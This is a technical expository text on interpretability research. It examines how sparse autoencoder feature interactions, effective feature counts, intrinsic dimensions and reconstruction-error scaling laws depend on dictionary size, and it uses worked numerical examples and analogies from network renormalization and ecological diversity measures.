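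Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model against the original network by perturbing both in the same way and comparing the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on the direction of the changes and clearly worse on their size, even though their replacement and completeness scores were higher.

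## Interaction counts and strengths when features split or merge

A pairwise interaction is the part of an effect that depends on two features together, so no attribution to a single feature can capture it. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of features, so larger dictionaries seem to make interactions much harder to handle, though how much this growth matters depends on which pairs one counts.

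### Counting pairs

A dictionary of m features has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Quadrupling the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 therefore multiplies the number of pairs by about sixteen, from 134 million to 2.1 billion. But an inactive feature adds nothing to the reconstruction, so an interaction contributes only when both its features are active. If 50 features are active on an input, there are 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 active pairs in either dictionary.

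The number of active features levels off in at least one case. In the 2024 PIBBSS summer programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared seven SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 features. The average number of features active on a token rose at first and then settled at about 30, which gives 435 active pairs per token. The number of possible pairs, meanwhile, rose from about 295,000 to 1.2 billion. A full table of interactions would therefore soon become unmanageable, but an explanation of one prompt could remain manageable.

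One can also count only the pairs of features that interact appreciably. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the SAE's decoder, so that "star" and "coffee" together can contribute something that neither contributes alone, such as Starbucks. In a 16,384-feature dictionary for GPT-2 Small, the 10,000 most heavily used features form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361, or 0.6 per cent, had a non-negligible interaction. The decoder builds all of these interactions from a small set of shared components, of which 64 are enough in practice, so they are far from independent. They help to reconstruct the activation and are not effects on later layers. The count comes from a single dictionary size, so it doesn't show how the number of interactions grows as the dictionary gets larger.

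Some interaction counts grow with dictionary size because of how researchers define a link. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) builds a graph of SAE features by keeping the 1 per cent of pairs whose firing is most closely related. Applied to dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, this rule would give 1.3 million and 21 million links, regardless of what the network computes.

### A quadratic effect under merging

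The strength of interactions is easiest to follow in a layer whose output is exactly quadratic. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied such layers, which multiply pairs of weighted sums instead of applying a threshold. They perform nearly as well as the standard kind. If the input is a sum of features with activations aᵢ, then the effect on any chosen output direction is

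y = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ,

where the coefficient qᵢⱼ depends on the layer's weights and the two features' directions. Terms with i = j are self-terms, and the rest are pairwise. (The error term can enter as one more feature.)

Suppose that all the coefficients are 1 and three features have activations 1, 2 and 3. The effect is then (1 + 2 + 3)² = 36, however we group them:

| Features | Self-terms | Pairwise terms | Total |
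|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| First two merged: 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| All merged: 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

Merging features conserves the total but moves pairwise terms into self-terms. The first merger moves the interaction between the first two features, 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, into the merged feature's self-term. The merged feature's interaction with the third feature is 6 + 12 = 18, the sum of the first two features' interactions with it.

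Conversely, splitting a feature can turn part of its effect into pairwise terms. If a feature with activation a and effect a² splits into k equal parts that fire together, each part has activation a/k and a self-term of a²/k². The self-terms add up to a²/k, so the remaining share of the effect, 1 − 1/k, is pairwise. This share is half for two parts and 90 per cent for ten. If only one part fires on each input, it carries all of the activation and none of the effect becomes pairwise. In general, the pairwise share is 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the fraction of the activation in part i. The share can be negative if the parts have opposite signs. For example, parts of +5, +4 and −3 have self-terms that add up to 50, so the pairwise terms must add up to −14 to give the original effect of 36.

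The additional interactions found in a larger dictionary may therefore be only the old feature's nonlinearity, spread over several parts. Removing spins on the square grid, by contrast, created couplings that the original model did not have.

Pairwise terms also depend on the choice of directions. The product ab is an interaction between a and b, but it equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², which has only self-terms in the variables a + b and a − b. Pearce and colleagues show that using the eigenvectors of the coefficient matrix as directions removes every pairwise term for a given output. These eigenvectors come from the weights, so they do not depend on the size of a dictionary for the layer's input. In classifiers of handwritten digits, a handful of eigenvectors per digit kept accuracy within about 0.01 per cent, and the leading eigenvectors were similar between training runs. But each output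 has its own eigenvectors, so they do not provide a single set of features for the whole layer.

The coefficients can also differ, unlike those in the table. Suppose the coefficient for interaction with a "meeting" feature is 1 for "Monday" and 3 for "Friday". A merged "weekday" feature would need a coefficient of 1 on Mondays and 3 on Fridays. If the two days are equally common and equally active, the best single value for the effective interaction is 2, which matches the average over the corpus but is wrong on every input. The two day features never fire together, so the split creates no interaction between them, but merging them still loses information.

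### How often features fire together

Clarke and colleagues found that the raw rate at which pairs of features fire together falls as the dictionary grows. This has to happen if the number of active features levels off while the number of pairs multiplies, so it is weak evidence that the parts of a split feature fire separately. Their comparison with chance is more useful. Two independent features would fire together at the product of their individual rates. Many pairs fired together less often than this and some more often, but pairs above the chance rate became less common in larger dictionaries.

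They also linked features that often fire together, relative to how often either fires, and found that the resulting clusters became fewer and smaller as the dictionary grew. They set the cutoff for a link so that the largest cluster had at most 200 features. The cutoff can therefore differ between dictionaries, which makes cluster sizes harder to compare than rates.

Individual clusters contain both kinds of split. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, seven features each respond to one day of the week, and a token can't be both Monday and Tuesday. An eighth feature fires alongside any of them when the token has no space before it. In Gemma-2-2B, features for "some of" and "all of" fire together on "most of", and their relative strength shifts gradually between "many of" and "almost all of". A downstream quadratic effect would therefore have a pairwise term for these two quantifier features but not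 for two day features.

The sparsity setting also affects this. The quantifier cluster comes from an SAE with about 80 active features per token. An SAE of the same width with 22 active features per token had a similar cluster, but its categories were more distinct and mixed less. Absorption stops a general feature from firing alongside a specific one, so their interaction becomes a self-term of the specific feature. Some pairs may never appear in a dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a critical level of co-occurrence above which its training algorithm cannot recover every feature.

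None of this directly tests the 1 − 1/k formula. Clarke and colleagues looked at all pairs of features, not only pairs that replace the same coarse feature. A direct test would calculate 1 − Σpᵢ² on each input for each matched group that stitching produces.

Features that often fire together do not necessarily interact strongly. Koromilas and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between how often two features fire together and how strong their learned interaction is. The covariance of ordinary SAE activations, which researchers might use as a substitute that takes less compute, had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, so it mostly measures which features fire together.

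### Interaction strength in language models

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured interactions through a model's behaviour. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, which form 120 pairs, and removed random subsets of them while keeping the rest of the activation fixed, including the error term. They recorded a score such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then predicted the score by adding up the individual feature effects and measured how much of the score's variance the sum did not explain.

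Across six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the median unexplained share at the main layers ranged from 1.5 to 8.2 per cent. In most cases, adding pairwise terms removed more than half of it. Earlier layers were usually less additive. For factual recall in Mistral, the unexplained share was 27 per cent at layer 8 and 5.5 per cent at layer 24. Part of this difference probably arises because an early activation passes through more layers before the output.

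These low figures don't mean that interactions make up only a few per cent of an effect. Take the feature with effect a² again and split it into ten equal parts that fire together. With all ten present, 90 per cent of the effect is pairwise. Now remove each part with probability one half. If n parts remain, the effect is (n/10)² of its full size, and n is usually close to 5, where a straight line fits this curve well. Individual effects then explain all but 4.3 per cent of the variance. For k parts the unexplained share is

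(k − 1) / ((2k − 1)(k + 1)).

| Equal parts | Pairwise share of the full effect | Variance that individual effects leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 4.3% |

The unsplit feature scores zero because the experiment either keeps or removes it, and a single on-or-off effect is always additive. Splitting it in two raises the unexplained share, and splitting it further lowers that share again, although the network does not change. Both columns therefore depend on resolution, and they can move in opposite directions.

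Ma and colleagues also tested how much the choice of features matters by replacing the 16 features' contributions with random mixtures that had the same sum and spanned the same directions. The SAE features were more additive than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral, individual effects left 2.2 per cent of the variance unexplained with SAE features and 12 per cent with the mixtures. This favours SAEs, since their features come closer to acting separately than arbitrary directions do. It also confirms that interaction strength depends on the features as well as the network.

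Comparing dictionaries of different sizes would need some care. In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the number of selected features from 6 to 20 raised the unexplained share from 4.6 to 8.7 per cent on a task that compares numbers. The 16 strongest features of a large dictionary may also cover less of the activation than the 16 strongest of a small one. A fairer experiment would remove a coarse feature from one dictionary and the whole group of features matched to it from the other. The study did compare six SAEs on one layer, but for a different purpose, and found that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how additive the features are.

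The effects of larger interventions can be much less additive. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 features, each at a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Individual effects left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this only to 39 per cent.

### A random graph that survives merging

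Network scientists face a similar problem when they merge the nodes of a graph and need to know how the links change. Garuccio, Lalli and Garlaschelli (2020), in *Multiscale network renormalization*, found a random graph for which the answer is exact. Each node has a positive weight, and a link joins nodes of weights x and y with probability

p = 1 − exp(−d x y),

independently of all other links. The constant d sets the overall density. When nodes merge, their weights add, d stays the same, and the merged node has a link to another node if any of its members had one.

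We can check this with d = 0.1 and three nodes of weight 1. The first and second nodes each link to the third with probability 1 − e^−0.1 = 0.095. The probability that neither does is 0.905² = 0.819, so if we merge them, the merged node links to the third with probability 0.181. Applying the formula to the merged node, which has weight 2, gives the same answer, 1 − e^−0.2 = 0.181. A simpler rule, p = d x y, fails this test. It gives each original node a link probability of 0.1, so the merged node should have probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, but applying the rule to the merged node gives 0.2.

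The exponential formula keeps its form when nodes merge because the probabilities of having no link multiply, so the exponents add, just as the pairwise terms between two groups of features do. Merging nodes in stages, in any order, therefore gives the same result as merging them all at once. The model can also include a factor for each pair of nodes, such as one that falls with distance. Merging replaces these factors with their weighted average, by the same arithmetic that gave "weekday" its coefficient of 2. Garuccio and colleagues show that, for independent links and additive weights, no other formula keeps its form under merging.

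They call such a network scale-invariant because the formula stays the same. This is weaker than being at a fixed point, because the weights grow with each merger, much as the Ising chain kept its form while its coupling changed. Merging conserves the total weight but not the number of links.

They tested the model on trade between 183 countries, with gross domestic product as the weight and a factor that falls with distance. They fitted d once, to the number of trading pairs, then merged neighbouring countries in stages until ten blocks remained. The model predicted the density and clustering of the merged networks well over a wide range of these stages, without refitting.

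Kadanoff grouped atoms into blocks by their positions. *Networks with many structural scales* (2024) explains that complex networks have no natural embedding in ordinary space, which long seemed to rule out the usual change of length scale. Several methods use a substitute for position. One places the nodes in a curved, hyperbolic space and merges those that lie close together. Another, box-covering, merges nodes that are a few links apart. The model of Garuccio and colleagues needs no positions and allows any grouping, with the ordinary lattice as a special case. It therefore suits dictionary features, which have no positions, but because every grouping is valid, it provides no criterion for which features belong together.

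No one appears to have published a fit of this model to a graph of SAE features or to an attribution graph. Later, *Geometry-free renormalization of directed networks* (2024) extended the approach to directed links, which attribution graphs have, and *Multi-Scale Node Embeddings for Graph Modeling and Generation* (2024) replaced the single weight with a vector that is summed when nodes merge. The model could be fitted to existing feature graphs, such as the one in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), which links features that occur in the same sentences and lines up with the chapters and subchapters of a biology textbook.

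Fitting the model to features would first require a weight that adds when features merge. A feature's total activation over a corpus is a reasonable candidate. The links are a bigger difficulty, because in the model they are only present or absent, whereas interactions between features have sizes and signs. If a researcher keeps only edges above 5, three edges of +2 all disappear, but the merged edge of +6 survives, which breaks the rule that a merged node has a link only if one of its members did. A feature's activation also changes with every token, unlike a country's output, which is fixed for a given year. The weighted average that defines an effective interaction changes too, so a single table of interactions between merged features can be right only on average.

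## Counting effective features and dimensions

The number of entries in a dictionary is a poor guide to how many features a network uses, because many entries rarely fire. A count that weights features by use might stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. One can also count the directions in which the activations vary, without using a dictionary.

### Weighting features by use

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each feature's activation over a large sample of inputs and divide it by the total for all features. This gives feature i a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares,

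F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Ten features with equal shares of the activation give F = 10. If one of four features has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, F is 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a layer is in superposition when F exceeds its number of neurons.

The measure F was validated on 100 toy networks, each of which represents 20 known features with 5 neurons. Reference values were calculated from the networks' own weights, and F was calculated from SAEs with 40 features trained on the networks' activations. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94, which shows that F ranks networks in roughly the right order, but not that its values are the right size. The correlation was weaker for very large dictionaries, where features could split.

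Bereska and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size directly, using networks with 64 hidden neurons. Each input selected one of three sets of four bits, and the network had to report whether that set contained an odd number of ones, so only a limited number of features could be meaningful. The SAEs had between 0.5 and 16 times as many features as the network had neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing at every size tested, which the researchers attribute to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

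The plateau may be partly due to these SAEs using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. Two features with the same direction then tend to fire together. To rebuild an activation of 1, two identical copies need activations of about 0.71 each, which raises the penalty (the sum of the activations) by 41 per cent. If an SAE learns its encoder and decoder separately, as many SAEs for language models do, the copies can have activations of 0.5 each without raising the penalty. The penalty then doesn't discourage splitting a feature, so a plateau is less certain.

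Bereska and colleagues also calculated F for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using public SAEs with 32,768 features for 512-dimensional activations. In one early MLP layer, about 21,000 features fired. The paper's text gives F as 5,600 for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000. Both numbers come from a single dictionary size, so they don't show whether a larger dictionary would change F.

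The researchers recommend comparing values of F only between networks analysed under identical settings. Such comparisons can still be informative. For instance, F fell sharply at the moment a network learning modular addition began to generalise, or "grok".

### How splitting changes the count

F can rise without any change in the network. If one of ten equally used features is split into two identical halves, each with 5 per cent of the activation, the entropy rises by 0.1 × ln 2 and F rises from 10 to 10 × 2^0.1, or about 10.7. If all ten are split this way, F doubles to 20.

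For any split in which the parts together keep the share of the feature they replace, the two counts obey an exact rule,

F(large) = F(small) × exp(Σ P H),

where the sum runs over the coarse features, P is a coarse feature's share, and H is the entropy of its division among its parts. The exponential is the effective number of parts per coarse feature. It resembles the constant A in the Ising chain, since it accounts for the detail that the coarse description drops.

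Compound features can break this rule because they change the total activation. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions with activations of 1 each, a single "blue square" feature needs an activation of only 1.41 to produce the same vector. The total falls from 2 to 1.41, which raises the share of every other feature in the dictionary.

F also depends on how we measure each feature's use. Suppose one feature fires on 10 per cent of tokens with activation 1, and another on 1 per cent with activation 10. Their average activations are equal, so F is 2. If we measure average squared activation instead, the rarer feature has 91 per cent of the total and F is 1.4. Bereska and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because squaring gives too much weight to outliers.

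Near-duplicate features are a practical problem for the count, and they are most common among the features with the largest share of activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) searched more than 600 SAEs for near-duplicates, defined as pairs of features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They ranked features by dominance, meaning a feature's average share of the activation on each input. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average. They also found that sparser SAEs tended to concentrate activation in fewer features, including in 17 of 18 combinations of width and SAE type for GPT-2 Small. The sparsity setting can therefore change F even at a fixed dictionary size.

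### Similarity-sensitive diversity

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure the diversity of a community, because the number of species depends on where taxonomists draw the boundaries. The usual indices also treat all species as equally different. Leinster and Cobbold complain in *Measuring diversity* that such an index rates six dramatically different species as no more diverse than six species of barnacle.

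Their remedy, published in 2012, adds a table Z of similarities, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if species i and j are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For each species they calculate

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ,

the average similarity between that species and an individual picked at random from the community. The diversity is then

D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ).

If no two species have anything in common, (Zp)ᵢ is pᵢ and D equals F. D is the q = 1 member of a family of measures whose parameter q controls how much rare species count. Rare species get the most weight at q = 0.

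Splitting one of ten SAE features into identical halves now leaves the count unchanged. Each half has a share of 0.05, but its average similarity to the whole set is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, the same as for the other nine features, so D = 10. Leinster and Meckes (2015) note in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* that accounting for similarity this way softens the effect of a somewhat artificial division into species.

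The Vendi Score, a relative of this measure from machine learning, uses eigenvalues. *The Vendi Score* (2022) multiplies each similarity Zᵢⱼ by √(pᵢpⱼ), finds the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy. It also gives 10 for identical halves, but the two measures differ if the halves are only partly similar:

| Similarity between the two halves | D | Vendi Score |
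|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The eigenvalues are expensive for a large dictionary. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the cost grows as the cube of the number of items, so doubling a dictionary's size makes the calculation about eight times as long. The similarity table for 65,536 features already has 4.3 billion entries. (If the similarities are cosines between directions, one can get the same nonzero eigenvalues from a much smaller matrix, with one row per neuron.)

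A similarity-sensitive count should increase when a real feature splits, because the parts usually differ. Suppose seven equally used features for the days of the week replace one "day" feature, and each pair has a similarity of 0.5. Considered alone, they count as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 features, compared with 7 by the entropy formula and 1 before the split. The increase from 1 to 1.75 measures a real distinction that the larger dictionary adds. The count will also rise, as it should, when the larger dictionary adds features for information that the smaller one missed altogether.

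No one appears to have published a measurement of Leinster and Cobbold's diversity or the Vendi Score on SAE features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, come closest. They give each feature a weight proportional to its average squared activation, then look for a way to move one dictionary's weights onto another's that moves little weight between dissimilar features. In the idealised case where a coarse feature splits into finer ones, its weight is divided among them in proportion to their own weights. The method shows where two dictionaries differ, but it doesn't give the effective number of features in either.

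### Which similarity?

Leinster and Cobbold allow any meaningful measure of similarity, such as genetic or functional similarity. For SAE features, researchers could compare directions, firing patterns or effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction similarity and firing similarity can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly. In their idealised split, the parts of a feature have the same direction but never fire on the same input. In the example with ten features, direction similarity would leave the count at 10, whereas firing similarity would raise it to 10.7.

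Zhang and Wang found two features in a 65,536-feature SAE for Pythia-160M whose effective count depends heavily on how we measure their similarity. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "its" and "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but they fired 316 and 57 times in total and only 7 times together, an overlap of 0.019. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the activations at positions where neither feature was active, the resulting changes in the model's output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Weighted equally and considered alone, the two count as 1.15 features by direction, 1.96 by firing and 1.03 by the effect of adding them.

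"Effect on the output" can mean different things. Zhang and Wang added both directions to the same inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues instead remove each feature where it naturally fires and compare the resulting changes. If the output responds linearly, the effect similarity of two features equals their firing similarity times the cosine of their directions' effects. Two features that never fire together therefore have an effect similarity of zero, even if adding either one would have the same result.

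The repair has a limit when features are compound. In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six separate features and a dictionary of nine combined features can each reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose that the six directions are perpendicular and all nine combinations are equally common. In the nine-feature dictionary, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a direction similarity of 0.5 because they share a colour. The firing similarity of two features is the average product of their activations divided by the product of the activations' root-mean-square sizes. In the six-feature dictionary, it is 1/3 between each colour and each shape, since a third of blue things are square and a third of square things are blue.

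| Similarity used for D | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| None (the entropy count F) | 6 | 9 |
| Directions | 6 | 3 |
| Firing | 3 | 9 |

None of the three rows gives the same count for both dictionaries. The Vendi Score with direction similarity comes closer, at 6 and 4.8. Multiplying the direction and firing similarities makes every pair of different features completely dissimilar, which returns the counts to 6 and 9. Similarity-sensitive counts can remove duplicates, but they do not give a dictionary of parts and a dictionary of combinations the same count. Leask and colleagues found many such combinations in large SAEs.

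Similarities may also need a scale of their own. Cosines can be negative, which Leinster and Cobbold's definition doesn't allow. They suggest turning a distance d between species into a similarity with the formula

Z = e^(−u d),

where u is a constant that the user chooses. Ten equally used, perpendicular features of unit length are all 1.41 apart. With u = 1 they count as 3.1 features, and with u = 5 as 9.9. As u approaches zero the count falls to 1, and as u grows it approaches F. The constant is a new resolution setting, although it has an advantage over dictionary size. A researcher can keep u fixed while the dictionary grows, so that features much closer together than 1/u count as nearly one feature, however many of them the SAE learns.

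### Dimensions without a dictionary

A dimension calculated directly from the activations avoids all of these choices about features. The simplest kind starts from the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons' activations vary together around their averages. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in activation space and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. Let vᵢ be the fraction of the total variance along direction i. Two common measures are then

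participation ratio = 1 / Σᵢ vᵢ²,

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ vᵢ ln vᵢ).

The effective rank applies the formula for F to shares of variance instead of shares of activation. Both the effective rank and the participation ratio equal n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions. For three directions with 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the variance, the participation ratio is 1.5 and the effective rank is 1.9. *BenchScope* (2026) uses the participation ratio to study how many separate abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures. It explains that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank and is more sensitive to the dominant directions.

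In the example with colours and shapes, both measures equal 4, because three colours vary in two dimensions once we subtract the average activation, and so do three shapes. The result is the same for the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries because the calculation uses neither. Like the unchanging total attribution to a logit, this independence follows from how the measures are defined, so it provides no evidence that the SAE's features are right. If we calculated the dimension from an SAE's reconstructions instead, it could change with dictionary size as the error term changed.

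These measures also cannot exceed the number of neurons. Activations of 512 neurons vary in at most 512 perpendicular directions, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are at most 512. For the toy networks with 20 features in 5 neurons, the limit is 5, so these measures cannot count features in superposition. Bereska and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to detect redundant SAE features from the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix. The Vendi Score has the same limit if its similarities are cosines between feature directions, since these lie in the same 512-dimensional space. The number of inputs sets a limit too, so activations from 100 tokens cannot give a participation ratio above 100.

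### Intrinsic dimension

If activations lie on a curved surface, the covariance matrix overstates how many numbers are needed to specify a point on it. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, but a single angle specifies each point's position. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which they vary locally, is 1. The difference could matter for language models, since Bereska and colleagues cite evidence of circular arrangements for time-related concepts.

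One way to estimate the intrinsic dimension is to count how many points lie within a distance r of a given point. For points spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, this count grows as r^d, so doubling r doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet. The slope of the log of the count plotted against log r estimates d.

Another estimator of the dimension d uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant nearby, the probability that r₂ is more than t times r₁ is t^(−d). For t = 2, this probability is one half on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, so an average of 0.1 implies a dimension of 10.

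Both estimators depend on distance. Imagine a strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide, evenly covered with points, and count neighbours from its centre:

| Distance doubles from | Neighbours multiply by | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 to 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The strip is effectively two-dimensional at distances much shorter than its width and one-dimensional at distances much longer. The estimated dimension of 1.3 only means that the measurement spans the transition between the two.

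With the nearest-neighbour method, the number of samples determines the distance at which dimension is measured. Twenty points on the strip are typically a few units apart and give an estimate near 1, while a million are typically less than a hundredth of a unit apart and give an estimate near 2. Sample size is then a hidden resolution setting, as dictionary size was. With activations, a larger sample may also pick up small variations that have little to do with the features of interest. In the example with colours and shapes, the activations take only nine distinct values, the closest of which are 1.41 apart. At any shorter distance their intrinsic dimension is 0, although their participation ratio is 4.

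Intrinsic dimension is measured at a particular distance, and that distance is a cutoff. A fair report would therefore give the dimension over a range of distances, or at least state the distance and the sample size. If the estimate stayed constant over part of that range, that would be evidence of structure that doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

Bereska and colleagues compare their feature counts with a 2019 study of intrinsic dimension by Alessio Ansuini and colleagues. Both quantities peak in the early or middle layers, though in Pythia-70M the feature count rises again in later layers. The two measures may respond to some of the same changes between layers, but their similar shape does not show that they are interchangeable. Researchers have also considered using intrinsic dimension to predict how SAE error falls as the dictionary grows.

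### What a dimension leaves out

The variance along a direction does not determine how much the network uses it. If activations vary equally along two directions, the participation ratio is 2. If we then multiply the activations along the first direction by ten and divide the next layer's weights for that direction by ten, the network produces the same outputs, but the first variance is now 100 times the second and the participation ratio is 1.02. The same change would alter the intrinsic dimension at any fixed distance, though not in the limit of very short distances.

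The effective dimension also doesn't show how later layers combine the directions. The activations for colours and shapes have a participation ratio of 4 whether the next layer responds to colour alone or only to blue squares. In the second case, colour and shape interact, so an explanation that treated them separately would fail. The participation ratio can also be calculated for an untrained network with random weights.

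One could include some of this information by measuring variation in the output instead. The Jacobian, J, is the table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each activation. Suvorikova and colleagues use it to compare features by their effects. If we multiply each activation's difference from the average by J before calculating the covariance matrix, the rescaling in the previous example cancels out, because J shrinks by the same factor as the activations grow. Directions that don't affect the output also no longer count. The result would still not depend on dictionary size, but it would depend on which outputs the researcher included. For example, the dimension could never exceed 1 for a single logit.

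## Growth rates as the dictionary gets larger

Even if counts and totals change with dictionary size, their scaling exponents may stay the same, as they can across different physical systems. For an SAE, the easiest rate to measure is how fast reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows.

### Directions around a circle

Some features vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle in activation space. Researchers call these features feature manifolds.

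Take a circle of radius 1 and an SAE that can use only one feature at a time. Its dictionary has n directions, spaced evenly around the circle at angles of 2π/n. The hardest points to reconstruct lie halfway between two directions, at an angle of π/n from each. The best the SAE can do is to find the closest point along the nearest direction, which leaves an error of length sin(π/n). The largest squared error is therefore

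sin²(π/n),

which is 0.095 for 10 directions and 0.024 for 20. The sine of a small angle is close to the angle itself, so the squared error is roughly (π/n)², and doubling the dictionary divides it by almost four.

On a surface of dimension d, each direction covers a patch of some radius r. The n patches together must cover the whole surface, so n × r^d stays roughly constant and r shrinks as n^(−1/d). The squared error is proportional to r² and therefore falls as

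n^(−2/d).

Doubling the dictionary removes 75 per cent of the error for a curve, 50 per cent for a two-dimensional surface and 13 per cent for a ten-dimensional one. Someone who measured an exponent of 0.2 could infer a dimension of 10.

This calculation assumes that only one direction is active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a limit for k active directions. For a sphere in a D-dimensional space, with k less than D, the squared error can't fall faster than n^(−2k/(D − k)). If D is 7, the largest possible exponent is 0.33 with one active direction, 0.8 with two and 1.5 with three. Once k reaches D, a few directions can reconstruct the sphere exactly. For example, four directions (up, down, left and right) can reconstruct the circle if two can be active together. We can therefore infer a dimension from an exponent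 only if we also know how many directions were active.

### The scaling law and its floor

OpenAI researchers fitted the best-known scaling law for SAEs to one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used TopK SAEs. For dictionary size n and k active features, the law has the form

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k),

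where L is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. Their fitted exponent is α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. With 50 active features it is 0.181, so doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 12 per cent.

B is the floor, the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need this term, but it greatly improved the fit. They suggest that part of the activations may be unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. The floor falls slowly as more features become active. The law holds only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of neurons.

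The exponent in this law depends on sparsity. It is also smaller for larger models in the GPT-4 family, and TopK SAEs have steeper curves than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active features.

Low error alone doesn't show that a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary with one active feature could have directions everywhere and reconstruct every activation perfectly, without finding any structure. Similarly, twenty directions reconstruct the circle better than ten, but they don't describe twenty separate concepts.

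### When one manifold takes most of the dictionary

A real dictionary has to represent many features at once. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how training divides the dictionary among them. They adapt a model by Ari Brill in which a neural network allocates its capacity among patterns in its data. They assume that the activations contain a set of true features in perpendicular subspaces, and that each dictionary feature serves only one of them. The average loss is then

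p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where pᵢ is the frequency of true feature i, nᵢ is the number of dictionary features assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss when it occurs. Training amounts to choosing the numbers nᵢ, which must add up to the dictionary size.

If every true feature is a single direction, each needs only one dictionary feature, and a dictionary of size n captures the n most common true features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature also falls as i^−(1+a), the part of the loss that a larger dictionary can remove falls as n^−a.

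If the true features are manifolds, extra dictionary features keep reducing the loss on each one. Suppose this loss falls as n^−b. In the best allocation, moving a dictionary feature from one manifold to another brings no gain, which makes nᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+a)/(1+b)). There are two cases:

- If b is greater than a, the number of true features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to the dictionary, and the loss falls as n^−a.
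- If b is less than a, the most common manifold keeps a fixed share of the dictionary. The number of discoveries grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)), and the loss falls as n^−b.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, for example, the most common manifold would take about a third of the dictionary, whatever its size, and doubling the dictionary would increase the number of discoveries by only 62 per cent. A single manifold can be enough to limit discovery. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features.

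A measured exponent may therefore describe either the shape of common manifolds or the frequencies of rare features, depending on which of a and b is smaller.

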